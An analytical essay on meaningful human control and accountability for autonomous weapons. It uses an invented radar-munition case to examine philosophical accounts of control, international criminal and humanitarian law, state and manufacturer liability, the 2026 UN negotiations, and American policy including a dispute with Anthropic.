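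The human in charge must also be able to act on what she knows. If an ambulance drives up to the front, the lieutenant must be able to call off the drone, or must have been able to keep the drone away from the road beforehand. She also needs time to judge whether the vehicle is an ambulance, and the authority to refuse the strike. A "reject" button gives her little control if her colonel reverses every rejection and removes officers who use it too often.

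Finally, the decision has to be part of her job. A mechanic standing behind her may understand the drone better than she does and be able to pull out a cable, but nobody has assigned him the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that whether someone is in control depends partly on their position in a recognised system of duties.

One person need not meet all five requirements. Miller describes a strike in which a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies video of him, their commander gives the order and an operator fires. He considers them all jointly responsible for the strike. But sharing the requirements can go wrong if no one both understands the weapon and has authority over it.

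### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013, a British minister told parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, however, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as legal if the system properly applied the law of war. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for controls on weapons, pointed out this tension in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). It argued that somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, so a promise of human control in that sense does not rule out any weapon.

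It called instead for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, with at least three requirements:

- The operator and those who plan the attack have adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects.
- A human takes a positive action to start the attack.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

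Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit Article 36 with first using the phrase "meaningful human control". Their own definition also requires people to make informed, conscious decisions and to have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful. Developers must have designed and tested the weapon, and the army must have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively. On this definition, much of the commander's control in the radar case depended on developers and trainers she may never have met.

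The munition in that case meets Article 36's second requirement, since the operator launched it by hand. It fails the first, because the list of protected sites was nine days old and the commander did not know what was in the annex. Whether she controlled an individual attack is also debatable. Article 36 allowed that one attack may include several targets, but said control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need separate consideration. A two-hour search of 100 square kilometres could end in a strike on any of several very different places, even if the munition can hit only one.

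### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a definition of meaningful human control that engineers could design for. They started from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control. In their version, when someone acts with a weapon, the weapon is part of the mechanism that has to be her own and responsive to reasons. So the people, procedures and machines together have to respond to reasons, even if the machine alone could not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

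Tracking requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. For example, a sensor tracks whether children are at a target if it would report them when they are there and not when they are absent. The system must also act on this information, so if the commander's reasons count against attacking when children are present, it must hold fire when they are.

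A system can produce good results while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. They do not demand perfection, and accept that someone has to decide how reliable a system must be.

The reasons need not be the operator's. Suppose designers build a weapon that will not fire at a marked hospital, and an operator orders it to fire at one. The weapon may be under meaningful human control because it does not carry out her order.

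Tracing requires that the system's actions can be traced back to the understanding of at least one human who helped design or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that other people may rightly blame her for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, whose responsibility traces back to her choice to drink. Similarly, suppose a pilot finds in an emergency that his collision-avoidance system prevents him from doing what he should. He may be responsible if he failed to check the system before take-off. If he did check it, and the designers had hidden the defect, the responsibility traces back to them.

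The munition in the radar case fails the first condition. The commander wanted to destroy air-defence radars and, presumably, to spare civilians, but the munition responded to a pattern of pulses. That pattern usually comes from a military radar, but this time the source was civilian, and the staff had no other way of learning this. Like the snow behind the wolves, the pattern was a substitute for the property that mattered.

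Whether the case meets the second condition depends on the reading of "in a position to understand". The commander knew that people would hold her to account, but not that the tests had left out weather radars. The procurement official knew about the tests, but not where the munition would be used. If the annex was on the commander's desk and she had an hour to read it, she was in a position to understand, and her failure to read it counts against her. If it was on page 600 of a manual that only engineers received, no one person had both kinds of understanding.

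In the careful version, by contrast, everyone had read full test results and the list was up to date. The commander understood the munition's error rate and knew she would have to answer for the mission, so the tracing condition holds. The tracking condition may hold too, if the error rate was within a reasonable threshold. The munition could therefore have been under meaningful human control and still have killed six people without anyone deserving blame for their deaths.

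### When a human approves every strike

If the original radar case included an approval step, the munition would send the operator the message "air-defence radar, 94%" and wait until she pressed a button. She would be in the loop, but the message would be the same for a military radar and for this weather radar. Since she would have no other information, her approval would not depend on the fact that matters most, whether the radar is military, and tracking would fail just as it did without her.

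Tracing can fail too. The developer knows the classifier was never trained on weather radars but assumes that whoever approves the strike will catch any mistake. The operator knows she will have to answer for the strike but takes "94%" to mean the target has been carefully checked. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate what the weapon can do.

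Each condition can also fail while the other is met. If the developer herself took over the console, one person would understand both the classifier and her own responsibility, but she still could not use the message to tell the two radars apart. Conversely, a system that compared every signal with a live register of civilian transmitters might track the commander's reasons very well, even if none of its users knew what it would do when the register went down.

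Several writers argue that involving a human does not guarantee adequate control. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premise that pressing "fire" when a computer indicates a target, without any real awareness, is not human control. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that adding a person at the end of the process gives only the appearance of control and distracts from earlier stages such as preparing the data. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told the British parliament that human control could fall to a morally unacceptable level even in a weapon that is not fully autonomous. This concern also applies to decision-support systems.

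### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a human to approve a machine's actions can make accountability worse by exposing that person to blame for what the machine does. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people misattribute responsibility to a human who had little control over an automated system. Elish compares the nearest operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

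One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the front page of the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. It emerged only later that the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

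In 2009, an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning then misled the crew, because it stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them.

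Unlike a responsibility gap, a moral crumple zone leaves someone with more responsibility than she deserves, often while others escape it. Elish says the idea goes beyond scapegoating, because it concerns how a system distributes control and blame. American aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and this has not changed as computers have taken over more of the flying.

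Her examples show that this happens, but not how often. She also discusses a case in which it didn't happen. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operators could not have known about the errors, and investigators had months to find them before the accidents became public. She infers that operators are most at risk of blame straight after a highly publicised accident.

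An operator who worked with a machine may still be to blame. Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had the information and the time to recover from the stall. Investigators can test a charge against an operator by asking what she would have had to notice, whether her equipment showed it, and whether she could have done anything about it. In the radar case with an approval step, the equipment does not show the operator what she would have to notice.

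### Control before, during and after an attack

People exercise much of their control over a weapon before it is used. According to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a British minister said in June 2013 that a person always sets the parameters when a defensive weapon operates automatically. Roff and Moyes similarly divide control into what people do before hostilities, during attacks and afterwards. The table applies some of these possibilities to the original radar case.

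| Control | How it could have helped | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Target type, set beforehand | The munition could have ignored frequencies that civilian radars use | The enemy could switch to those frequencies |
| Area, set beforehand | A search area of 5 km by 5 km would have covered a quarter of the ground | The weather radar might have been in that quarter |
| Duration, set beforehand | A limit of one hour would have ended the search ten minutes before the munition found the signal | It might have found the signal sooner |
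| Number of attacks, set beforehand | A pause after the first strike could have prevented a second strike like it | It would not have saved the six technicians |
| Watching and recalling, during the mission | Someone with a video link might have seen the technicians | The enemy could jam the link |
| Investigation, afterwards | It could have led the air force to withdraw or retrain the classifier | It would have come too late for the six |

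Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report a disagreement over whether limits set beforehand are enough for human control. Peter Asaro and others hold that a human must make a decision close in time to each attack. Roorda argues that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, because they will then use the weapon only where it can carry out their intentions. On this view, commanders who use it elsewhere are clearly to blame.

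Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close to the attack in space or time. But they think he relies too much on current procedures, which cannot ensure that commanders understand a new weapon or feel that its actions are their own. They add that changing the surroundings can make control easier. For example, a self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may be safe enough on a road that cyclists cannot enter. Miller makes a similar point about trenches that civilians left long ago.

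Limits set beforehand are therefore only as reliable as the planner's information about the area. That information may stay accurate for days on the open sea but go out of date within an hour in a town. This is why Roff and Moyes require a user to start an attack while her information is still relevant. The nine-day-old list in the radar case might have been good enough for a desert, but not for a valley where the weather service was still setting up equipment.

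Control during a mission also varies in strength. A person on the loop may have only what Bode calls a "time-restricted veto". The weapon fires if she hesitates, whereas a weapon with a person in the loop does not fire until that person approves. Miller therefore thinks an army should prefer a weapon with a human in the loop whenever such a weapon is fit for the task.

Holding people accountable after a strike affects later strikes. Roff and Moyes argue that people take more care if they expect to face consequences, and that those consequences should reach the organisations that produce the weapons as well as the individuals who use them. Otherwise, punishment may create a moral crumple zone.

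### Ten minutes or twenty seconds

An invented example shows how much a reviewer's ability to catch errors can depend on time. Software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer with ten minutes for each target catches 80 of the wrong ones, and a reviewer with twenty seconds catches 20. Neither rejects any of the 900 correct nominations.

| | Ten minutes each | Twenty seconds each |
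|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations caught | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong strikes left | 20 | 80 |
| Strikes approved | 920 | 980 |
| Share of approved strikes that are wrong | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| Total review time | About 167 hours | About 5.6 hours |

Both reviewers are in the loop and approve every strike, but the faster one misses four times as many mistakes. Suppose the slower reviewer catches every mistake that the faster one does. Then 60 of the 80 wrong strikes happen only because of the pace, and whoever set the pace has to answer for them before the reviewer does. Either reviewer would have missed the other 20, so an investigator should look for their cause in the software and the intelligence behind it.

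The slower review takes about 161 extra hours, or 2.7 hours for each additional mistake caught. This is a lot for one person, but 21 people could do the whole review in a single eight-hour shift. An army that says it has no time for careful review may be unwilling to assign the staff.

Extra time helps a reviewer only if she can use it to check the software's summary against other information. Ten minutes may be enough to find a mistake if she can consult fresh images or telephone someone near the target, but if she has only the summary, she may spend the time rereading it.

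### Vagueness, speed and decency

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" might be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". States could all endorse it while disagreeing about which weapons it rules out. Horowitz and Scharre also distinguish those who see it as a way to make sure attacks comply with existing law from those who see it as an extra requirement. On the second view, a weapon that broke no existing rule would still be illegal if nobody had meaningful control over it.

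Article 36 (2016) replied that it had always offered the phrase as a way of structuring the debate. Roff and Moyes likewise say that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that people still have to agree on a definition. This is a fair defence of the phrase in diplomacy, where states have since argued over the wording, but it would not help a lieutenant decide whether she may launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a more precise definition, though they admit that people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant and how responsive a system must be. Armies already train officers to apply proportionality, which is no more exact, and they could train them to apply a standard of control by setting limits for each weapon on area, duration, number of attacks and minimum review time.

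The objection from speed is that some attacks happen too fast for human judgement. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 6 kilometres in 20 seconds, so a ship's crew may have to let its guns fire automatically. But the captain can exercise her judgement earlier, when she decides whether to switch the guns to automatic while fishing boats or airliners are nearby. Horowitz and Scharre hold that a fighter pilot has meaningful control even when he has only seconds to fire at an enemy he can see only on his instruments. Unlike the operator with her message and button, he has well-tested instruments and can use his long training to understand what they show him.

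Roff and Moyes accept that where a weapon is too fast for people to intervene, another system or process might do so instead. Such a safeguard may save lives, but no human judges the attack itself, so human control consists in having chosen and tested the safeguard. That may be enough for missiles over open water, but not for attacks in a town, where an officer would have to judge who is present at that moment. If there is no time to do so, she can keep control only by not using the weapon there. Holding back carries a real risk, because an enemy who accepts less control may strike first. Saxon has observed that the military value of speed may influence how much human judgement armies consider acceptable.

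The last objection is that human control does not ensure ethical conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. In their example, a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she understands what she is doing. Article 36 also conceded that humans can choose to break the rules, but argued that the law gets its force from people who could break them and choose not to.

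Miller notes that "meaningful" control can mean either effective control or control that a person exercises in a morally correct way. In the second sense, a commander who deliberately bombed a refugee camp with a perfectly obedient weapon would lack meaningful control, and it would be odd if she could use that as a defence. It is better to say that she had full control and to blame her for how she used it. Protecting the refugees also requires something that no standard of control supplies, such as a subordinate who refuses the order.

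## Law and state policy: who can be held to account

In the radar case, nobody had grounds to refuse an order, because the mission looked lawful to everyone who worked on it. The technicians' families would learn of the mistake only afterwards. They could press for a criminal trial, or seek compensation from the state or the manufacturer. A court would ask whether it had the power to hear the case, what a particular person knew, and what a treaty required of them, rather than who deserves blame in general.

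### Crimes by the people who used the weapon

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty. Article 25 limits the court's jurisdiction to natural persons, meaning human beings, so it could not try the munition or the company that made it. The article covers anyone who commits a crime, alone or with others, and anyone who orders it or helps with it.

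Prosecutors must also prove the accused's state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. Under Article 30, a person is guilty only if he acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". An officer who blows up a bridge knowing that this will kill the passengers on a bus crossing it therefore intends their deaths, even if he only wanted to stop a tank behind the bus.

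It is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects, or to launch one knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Neither description fits the radar case. The commander wanted to destroy air-defence radars and did not know that the technicians were there. Even someone who knew the test results would have known only that the munition might go wrong about one time in fifty.

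A general who plans a long campaign with autonomous weapons can be almost certain that at least one attack will go wrong, but the same is true of a campaign with artillery. Prosecutors would have to show that he directed a particular attack at civilians, and he doesn't know in advance which attack will go wrong.

Suppose instead that the commander had read the annex and knew that the weather service was setting up equipment somewhere in the valley. She launched anyway because a new list of protected sites would have taken an hour. She didn't want to hit a weather radar, but she was reckless because she knew there was a serious risk and had no good reason for taking it. Lawyers in continental Europe use a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees that harm may follow and accepts it.

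Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, examined this problem in a 2021 article on autonomous weapons and the war crime of attacking civilians. People who use such a weapon will seldom want to kill civilians, but they may well know that it could. A court can convict them only if the crime covers people who knowingly take that risk. If it doesn't, criminal law has a gap in the cases where autonomous weapons are most likely to cause harm.

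The ICC's judges have mostly read Article 30 narrowly. One chamber accepted *dolus eventualis* in 2007, in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, but another rejected it in 2009 and later judgments have required near-certainty. Supporters of the narrow reading point out that the states that drafted the statute left recklessness out of Article 30. They add that Article 22 requires judges to resolve any ambiguity in the definition of a crime in favour of the accused.

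Those who favour the broader reading rely on the words "unless otherwise provided". They argue that the crime of "intentionally directing" an attack requires intent only for the attack itself, and that recklessness about whether the people attacked are civilians is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view of the older offence of wilfully attacking civilians. In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who had besieged Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" includes recklessness. The reckless commander might therefore be guilty under that tribunal's law but not under the ICC's.

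Judges can also infer intent from the choice of weapon. In 1995, Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, had rockets fired at Zagreb from so far away that they could not hit a specific target. The Yugoslavia tribunal treated this as evidence that he had directed the attack at civilians. Prosecutors would have similar evidence against a commander who released an unpredictable weapon over a crowded city. The munition in the radar case searched a valley for one kind of signal, so its use suggests no such intent.

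### A commander without a criminal subordinate

The Yugoslavia tribunal set out a three-part test for command responsibility in 1998, in a case about the Čelebići prison camp:

- The accused was the superior of the person who committed the crime, and had effective control over that person.
- She knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinate was about to commit the crime or had done so.
- She failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the subordinate.

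Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies a "should have known" standard to military commanders, which is usually thought to demand more vigilance. It also requires that the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control her forces properly.

In everyday language, the munition was under the commander's control until launch. But command responsibility depends on somebody else's crime, and the munition cannot commit one because it has neither intent nor knowledge. The second and third parts of the test therefore cannot be met, because there is no crime for the commander to have known about and no criminal for her to punish. She could scrap the remaining munitions, but that would be a repair rather than a punishment.

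Legislators could create a new offence of failing to stop a machine from doing what would be a crime if a human did it, but this would help less than it seems to. Nobody could recall the munition after launch, so the commander could have prevented the strike only beforehand. The court would mainly have to decide whether she took enough care when she ordered the mission. A law against careless launches could address that directly, without treating the munition as a soldier.

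The same limit applies to human subordinates who make mistakes. If a gunner carelessly shells the wrong road, he has probably not committed a crime under the Rome Statute, so his commander isn't liable for one either. Command responsibility still applies when people use a machine to commit a crime. If an operator deliberately set a weapon to search a refugee camp and her colonel found out and did nothing, he could be guilty under the ordinary rule.

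### Checking the target and reviewing the weapon

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, puts duties on people before anything goes wrong. Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions in checking the target and choosing a weapon, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. In the radar case, the aircraft were due at dawn, so the staff could not have surveyed the whole valley on foot. But if the analyst could have obtained a current list by telephone, relying on one that was nine days old was probably a breach. The choice of weapon also matters, because an army that chooses a weapon it cannot call back has to do more of its checking before launch. A munition with a video link might have let someone see the technicians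 and abort the attack.

Violating Article 57 is not in itself a war crime under the Rome Statute. It may lead to military discipline and make the state liable, but the ICC could convict someone only if the violation formed part of a crime committed with the required intent.

Article 36 of the Protocol applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. In a proper review of the munition, the reviewers would have asked where its classifier had never been tested. They might then have approved it for use only where the air force had an up-to-date register of civilian radars, so that the lack of tests restricted its use instead of only being noted in an annex.

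A weapon that learns or receives software updates can change so much that its earlier review no longer covers it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Geneva group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, therefore asked states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. Under such a rule, retraining the classifier on new recordings could require a new review.

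Some states, including the United States and Türkiye, are not parties to the Protocol. Ukraine's delegate said that some of them have effective reviews anyway, while some parties have none (United Nations, 2026). He called review an emerging standard of international law. Britain saw particular value in states voluntarily sharing how they carry out reviews. Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish its findings, so the technicians' families might never learn what the reviewers knew.

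### The responsibility of the state

A state is responsible under international law for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. The families' government would not have to prove that any one person committed a crime, or that the munition was an agent, because the air force's own people chose the munition, the valley and the list.

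Holding the state responsible avoids much of the problem of many hands. A court need not divide the fault between the analyst and the procurement official, since both acted for the state. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) affirms the general principle that the state is responsible for wrongful acts involving these weapons.

In the careful version of the case, the air force took every feasible precaution, so it did not break Article 57. It still struck a civilian object, which the law forbids armies to target, but lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake excuses the state. If it does, the state owes the families nothing.

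Even a clear breach can be hard to pursue. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012, it held that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by allowing claims over German war crimes in the Second World War. The families would therefore probably have to sue in the courts of the state that killed their relatives, or persuade their own government to bring a claim for them.

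### Developers and their companies

Under Article 25, someone who helps with a crime is liable only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it or knowingly contribute to a group that aims to commit one. The developer in the radar case wanted her classifier to find military radars. A war crime must also be connected with an armed conflict, and she may have finished the classifier years before the war.

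Bo argued in 2022 that programmers can sometimes be responsible for crimes committed with a weapon, even though they are remote from its use. Their control begins during development and can extend to how the weapon behaves in use, if they could foresee the risk that someone would commit a crime with it. A developer who trained a weapon to treat every adult man in a district as a soldier would be a clear case. A developer who concealed a failed test would be a less clear one, because she might only have wanted to keep the contract.

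The families could also sue the manufacturer for damages. In the United States, the manufacturer could raise the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash because the escape hatch opened outwards and could not be pushed open against the water. The Court held that a supplier isn't liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. The manufacturer could argue that the procurement official knew about the missing tests and accepted the munition anyway.

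American courts also reject claims that arise from combat. In 1992, an appeals court dismissed a suit by families of passengers on an Iranian airliner that an American warship had shot down in 1988. The families had sued both the government and companies that helped build the ship's air-defence system. Other countries' rules vary, but a manufacturer that sells only to its own government can usually expect some protection.

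### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, proposed another remedy in 2016: states should pay for what she called war torts. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation, such as carelessly flooding a neighbour's house. She used "war torts" for serious violations of international humanitarian law that make the state responsible whether or not anyone committed a crime. She argued that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be guilty of a war crime.

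That proposal still required a violation. In 2022, Crootof extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful acts that harm civilians. Under this extension, the families in the careful version of the radar case could receive compensation even if nobody had broken any rule.

Such a system could also change how militaries prepare. Suppose an air force plans 200 attacks with the munition, and 2% of them will hit the wrong target, killing six people each time. If it must pay $500,000 for each death, the four mistaken strikes will cost $12 million. Further tests that cost $2 million and halve the error rate would save $6 million in payments. The air force would have a reason to run the tests even if no court would call it careless for skipping them.

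A rich state might treat the payments as a cost of fighting. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic objected that compensation without fault helps victims but does not hold anyone accountable. They are right that it assigns no blame, but accountability also includes repairing harm. If everyone took proper care, a criminal conviction would be unjust and compensation is more fitting. The greater obstacle is that states would have to agree to pay for harm they can now legally cause.

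### Whether the law has a gap

*Mind the Gap* concluded that existing law would often leave nobody accountable for what a fully autonomous weapon does. It accepted that courts could convict someone who deliberately used a robot to kill civilians. But it argued that if the robot acted unforeseeably, neither criminal law nor command responsibility would hold anyone responsible, and legal immunities and the cost of suing would keep most victims from bringing civil claims.

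Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher had already defended the opposite view in 2013. They argued that a human has to decide how to program a weapon and whether to use it in a particular place, and remains answerable for those decisions even if no human controls the attack itself. Charles Dunlap, a retired American general and military lawyer, replied in 2016 that the critics overlooked ordinary military law. American military courts, for example, can convict for dereliction of duty or for a death caused by culpable negligence, neither of which requires intent to kill civilians.

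The table shows how the possible proceedings apply to three versions of the radar case. In the reckless version, the commander had read the annex and knew about the weather service's equipment.

| Proceeding | Reckless version | Original case | Careful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of the commander at the ICC | Disputed: depends on whether recklessness is enough | Fails: she did not know | Fails: she did not know |
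| Command responsibility | Fails: no subordinate committed a crime | Fails for the same reason | Fails for the same reason |
| Military trial under national law | Likely to succeed | Possible against the analyst, if updating the list was his job | Fails: nobody neglected a duty |
| Claim against the state | Strong, if a court can hear it | Probably good, if a court can hear it | Disputed: the mistake may excuse the state |
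| Suit against the manufacturer in the United States | Likely to fail | Likely to fail | Likely to fail |
| War tort, if states adopted the 2022 proposal | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Dunlap's reply is convincing in the case of the reckless commander and perhaps the analyst. It is less helpful to the families, because the army that benefited from the mission decides whether to hold a trial. Human Rights Watch is most persuasive about practical obstacles like this one.

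But most of the table would look the same if a human pilot had mistaken the weather radar for a military one. He too would lack the intent that the ICC requires, and the state would have the same immunities. The law already leaves many honest mistakes in war without a remedy. Replacing the pilot with a machine removes one person whose care a military court could have examined, and divides what he might have known among people who each knew only part of it. A state can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who must know what. If regulations had required the commander to read the list of untested radars before every launch, she would either have known about the risk or have clearly neglected her duty.

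### The elements of September 2026

States have discussed such rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked the expert group to formulate the elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. On its last day, 4 September 2026, the chair proposed stopping the clock so that delegates could finish that night, and they adopted a report by consensus.

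According to the UN transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair summarised the elements they had agreed. The elements describe which weapons they cover and affirm that international humanitarian law applies. They also include prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgement, ways to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

The description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. Before adoption, the chair also recorded an understanding about groups of targets, which appears in another United Nations transcript. Under that understanding, a weapon may fall outside the description if officers themselves chose the particular formation it attacks, but it falls within the description if they set only a category and the system selects which objects in that category to attack. "Air-defence radars" is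 a category, so the munition in the radar case would count.

The December 2025 draft had contained a whole section on accountability. According to that section, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable for their decisions, because responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". States would have to operate these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and investigate incidents that might involve violations. They should also give users understandable displays and train them in what the weapon can and cannot do.

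Near the end, on 3 September, the chair removed a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, according to the United Nations (2026). Some delegations refused to accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

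Traceability matters most for accountability, although delegates did not agree on its meaning. Britain explained that engineers use the word to mean the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, including the data behind it, not the ability to trace a strike to a responsible person. In another United Nations transcript (2026), the United States preferred to delete the paragraph containing the term, and Israel agreed because the standard was unclear. Pakistan could not see how anyone would ensure accountability without traceability. An investigator in the radar case would need the munition's log to learn whether the classifier had confused two signals or someone had entered the wrong limits, and without the log she might not know whom to question.

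On 3 September the draft still included the statement that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Russia proposed adding "responsibility" to that half of the sentence and "accountable" to the other half. The United States asked for time because delegates disagreed about whether "accountable" means the same as "responsible" or refers to punishing people who have broken a rule. The statement probably survived in some form, since Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions and the chair confirmed that measures on accountability were adopted, but neither quotes the final wording.

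Even in its original form, the statement doesn't identify who is accountable for a particular death. It does prevent an officer from excusing herself by saying that the machine decided. But in the careful version of the radar case, nobody had any blame to transfer.

The elements are also not law. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye stated for the record that they create no new obligations, and that the word "must" in them only reflects duties a state already has. It added that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law. Supporters of a treaty regarded the elements as a minimum to build on.

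### Two more years of talks

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. In October, 163 states voted in a United Nations General Assembly committee for a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. But at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention in November, any single party could block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

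Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing arguments for further prohibitions or restrictions. It argued that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons can help armies comply with it, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. At the conference, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. China had supported developing rules under the Convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

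The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". A group of experts has two years to work out the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews quotes the United Nations' disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the agreement a "significant achievement" that keeps a treaty possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

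In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of also killing civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire such weapons. It would exclude other objects as targets because their use can change. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning, for example, may carry only civilians by the afternoon.

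These rules would make many attacks safer and would be easier to enforce than a general duty to exercise judgement. A commander who sent an autonomous weapon to attack people would break the rule as soon as she launched it, whatever she knew about the individuals it found. But the rules limit what a weapon may be sent to attack, and a classifier can still mistake a civilian object for a permitted target. The draft's provisions on training and investigation might have mattered more for the families in the radar case.

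### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (March 2026) notes, but a January 2023 directive sets conditions on both. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in urgent cases. People who authorise or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war.

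This procedure could help with accountability because it records the names of the officials who accepted a weapon's known error rate. But those officials answer to their own department, and a dead technician's family has no right to see what the officials signed.

The United States also resisted the term "human control" at the expert group's session in March 2026. It proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026), a report for a women's peace organisation that campaigns for a ban. The difference could matter in court, because an operator who approves a strike after twenty seconds with a misleading summary may have acted in good faith and with as much care as the time allowed, but without much control.

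A few weeks earlier, the Pentagon had pressed Anthropic to change the terms of use for its AI model, Claude. Anthropic prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power such weapons. When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a "supply chain risk". Varella adds that, despite this, the military kept using Claude in its war on Iran.

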